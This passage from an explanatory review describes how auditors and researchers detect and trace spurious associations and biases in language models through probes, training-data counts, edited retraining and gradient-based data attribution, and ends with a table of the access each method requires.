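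The surname link also connects a name in the prompt to a country in the answer, while these clusters connect possible outputs with each other. "Russia" and "Moscow" could belong to one cluster in a model that never guesses anyone's birthplace. Fine-tuning could remove the surname link by changing earlier layers while leaving the output layer unchanged. Miyashita ran no behavioural tests, so the result is evidence that structure in the weights survives post-training, but not that associations do.

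### Recall and truth

Although activations depend on the prompt, they may not reveal that an answer about Petkov is wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, whether or not the answer is true. For example, a model that links Barack Obama with Chicago can use that link to answer correctly that he studied there, or wrongly that he was born there.

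Researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual prompts and sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject, the person or thing the prompt was about. They measured this by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and recording how much its predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 other errors.

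The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, other | Mistral, associated | Mistral, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
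| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The probes were only somewhat better than guessing at finding errors that come from a spurious association, but they were good at finding other errors. An auditor who trained a probe mostly on other errors could therefore get a high overall score and still miss most of the errors that come from an association.

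Some of this similarity follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors, because they classed errors as associated if they depended on the subject, as correct answers do. This objection applies especially to the attention results. But associated errors and correct answers also responded alike when the researchers disrupted the activations at the subject and at the last token, and the sorting didn't use those disruptions.

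The same difficulty affected refusal training. When trained on examples of associated errors, Llama learned to refuse only 33% of the prompts that had led to such errors, compared with 82% when both the training examples and the prompts involved other errors.

The Obama error is about a famous person, whereas the surname link applies to strangers. Associated errors made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of its answers about the least popular. The argument may still extend to surnames, because Wang and colleagues' linear probe also performed worse as they strengthened the surname link. Tan and colleagues' probes did better on consistent errors, possibly because that group includes errors with other causes.

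Next-token training does not require a model to represent truth separately from frequency. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that small models trained on equal amounts of correct and incorrect mathematics preferred the correct answer only 47% of the time when all the errors followed a single rule, but 90% of the time when the errors followed ten different rules. The correct answer's share of the probability, measured against all the false answers together, did not rise, so the models seem to have preferred it because each false answer had become rarer. A surname association is like the single rule because it repeatedly leads to the same wrong answer.

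### Counting words and editing the data

An auditor who has the training data can count how often names ending in "-kov" appear with Russia. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses such frequencies to estimate a model's prior expectations. It describes a shortcut as a case where those expectations favour one answer while the prompt supports another.

Counts from training data can predict a model's behaviour fairly well. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) built simple models from the word counts in OLMo 2's training data and found that OLMo 2's links between years and verb tenses followed the same distribution. But a high count doesn't prove that a model uses a link, and counts can miss a link that the model assembles from separate documents, as Hahm and colleagues' models did with owls and Gumi.

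In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested whether pretraining data caused gender bias in OLMo 2 by editing part of the data and repeating that part of the training. They changed stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender in documents that mentioned professions for which the model showed a gender bias. This reduced the bias in both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models.

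They also removed documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", just before the model would have learned it. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Removing every document that mentioned either half stopped the learning completely, but required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Co-occurrence was therefore only one cause of what the model learned. The edits covered only a few hundred training steps early in pretraining, so they don't show whether the reduction in bias would last until the end of pretraining.

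### Tracing an answer to its documents

Training-data attribution methods try to find the documents that produced a given answer. Many compare gradients, scoring a document highly if training on it pushes the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested these methods by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that they knew which documents taught each fact. They then checked whether each method ranked those documents first. A method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when only one taught each fact, but fewer than 10% of the documents when 50 did. The success rate of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

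Part of the problem is that the usual loss produces almost no gradient for a token the model already expects. If p is the probability of the token, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds are −ln(p/(1 − p)). For a model that already gives "Russia" a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the other one. The stronger the association, the less its supporting documents stand out.

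Yu and colleagues therefore used the negative log-odds and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, so that irrelevant words didn't outweigh the important ones. In one test with 50 documents per fact and many misleading documents, a simple gradient method found 1% of the right documents. Either change alone raised this to 30–35%, and both raised it to 100%.

This is a large improvement, but each of those documents contained the fact in question. No document in the "-kov" corpus gives Petkov's birthplace, and the association comes from hundreds of biographies of other people, each contributing a little. Keyword search also did well in the experiment because the invented names were distinctive. It would work for "-kov" too if the auditor already suspected surnames.

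These methods require a lot of computing because they need gradients for every document they examine. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced the origins of particular components of a model instead of whole answers, which requires less computing. This still took 11.6 hours on an A100 GPU for a model with only 14 million parameters, and the time grew roughly in proportion to model size. Better software helps somewhat. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes a library that runs on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest earlier ones.

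Most biases have no obvious source, even when all the fine-tuning data is available. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 7B to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, for which it always chose the monarch. They called a bias "deep" if the model usually gave the same answer when the question arose in everyday scenarios, and "shallow" if it didn't. Deep biases affected 9.8% of 4,442 questions in the pretrained model and 12.6% after all of post-training, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. This pattern fits the other evidence that pretraining leaves lasting tendencies, although choosing the monarch isn't an error.

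Vo and colleagues then searched the instruction data for examples that could explain 1,590 biases in the instruction-tuned model. Some had a clear source. For instance, the model chose 42 most often when asked for a random number, and one example in the data gave 42 in reply to the same kind of request. Only a small fraction of the biases had such a match, and the researchers suggest that most come from patterns spread over many examples. However, they searched only for short answers to prompts that contained the word "random" and the question's key words, so they would also have missed some less obvious single sources.

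Vo and colleagues also report that deep biases are harder to remove than shallow ones. Further fine-tuning on varied answers cut deep biases from 10.8% to 6.3% of questions and shallow ones from 25.0% to 14.7%. Deep biases fell less in percentage points, but proportionally both fell by about two fifths.

### What an outside auditor can use

These methods need very different kinds of access, and an outside auditor can use only those that the developer's releases allow.

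| What the auditor has | What this makes possible |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | Matched pairs, consistency checks and comparisons with other models |
| The finished model's weights | Probes, steering and inspection of the output layer |
| The base model's weights as well | Comparing the model before and after post-training |
| The weights and the fine-tuning data | GRASP and tracing answers to fine-tuning examples |
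| The pretraining data, even without weights | Counting co-occurrences |
| All data, weights, intermediate checkpoints and optimiser states | Repeating part of pretraining on edited data |

Optimiser states are the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight and needs to resume training exactly where it stopped. The OLMo models come with all these materials, which is why so many of the tracing studies use them. Other open models come with less. OpenAI released only the post-trained version of GPT-OSS-120B, so Miyashita couldn't compare it with its base model. Vo and colleagues measured biases in Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from their answers, but could trace biases to training examples only in OLMo.

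For a closed model, an auditor can count co-occurrences in a public corpus such as Wikipedia, as Wang and colleagues did, and use the counts to choose which cues to test with matched pairs. The counts may differ from those in the model's training data, but the matched pairs would still show whether each cue affects the model's answers. Cheang and colleagues suggest that researchers and developers could also arrange partial access to the internals of closed models.
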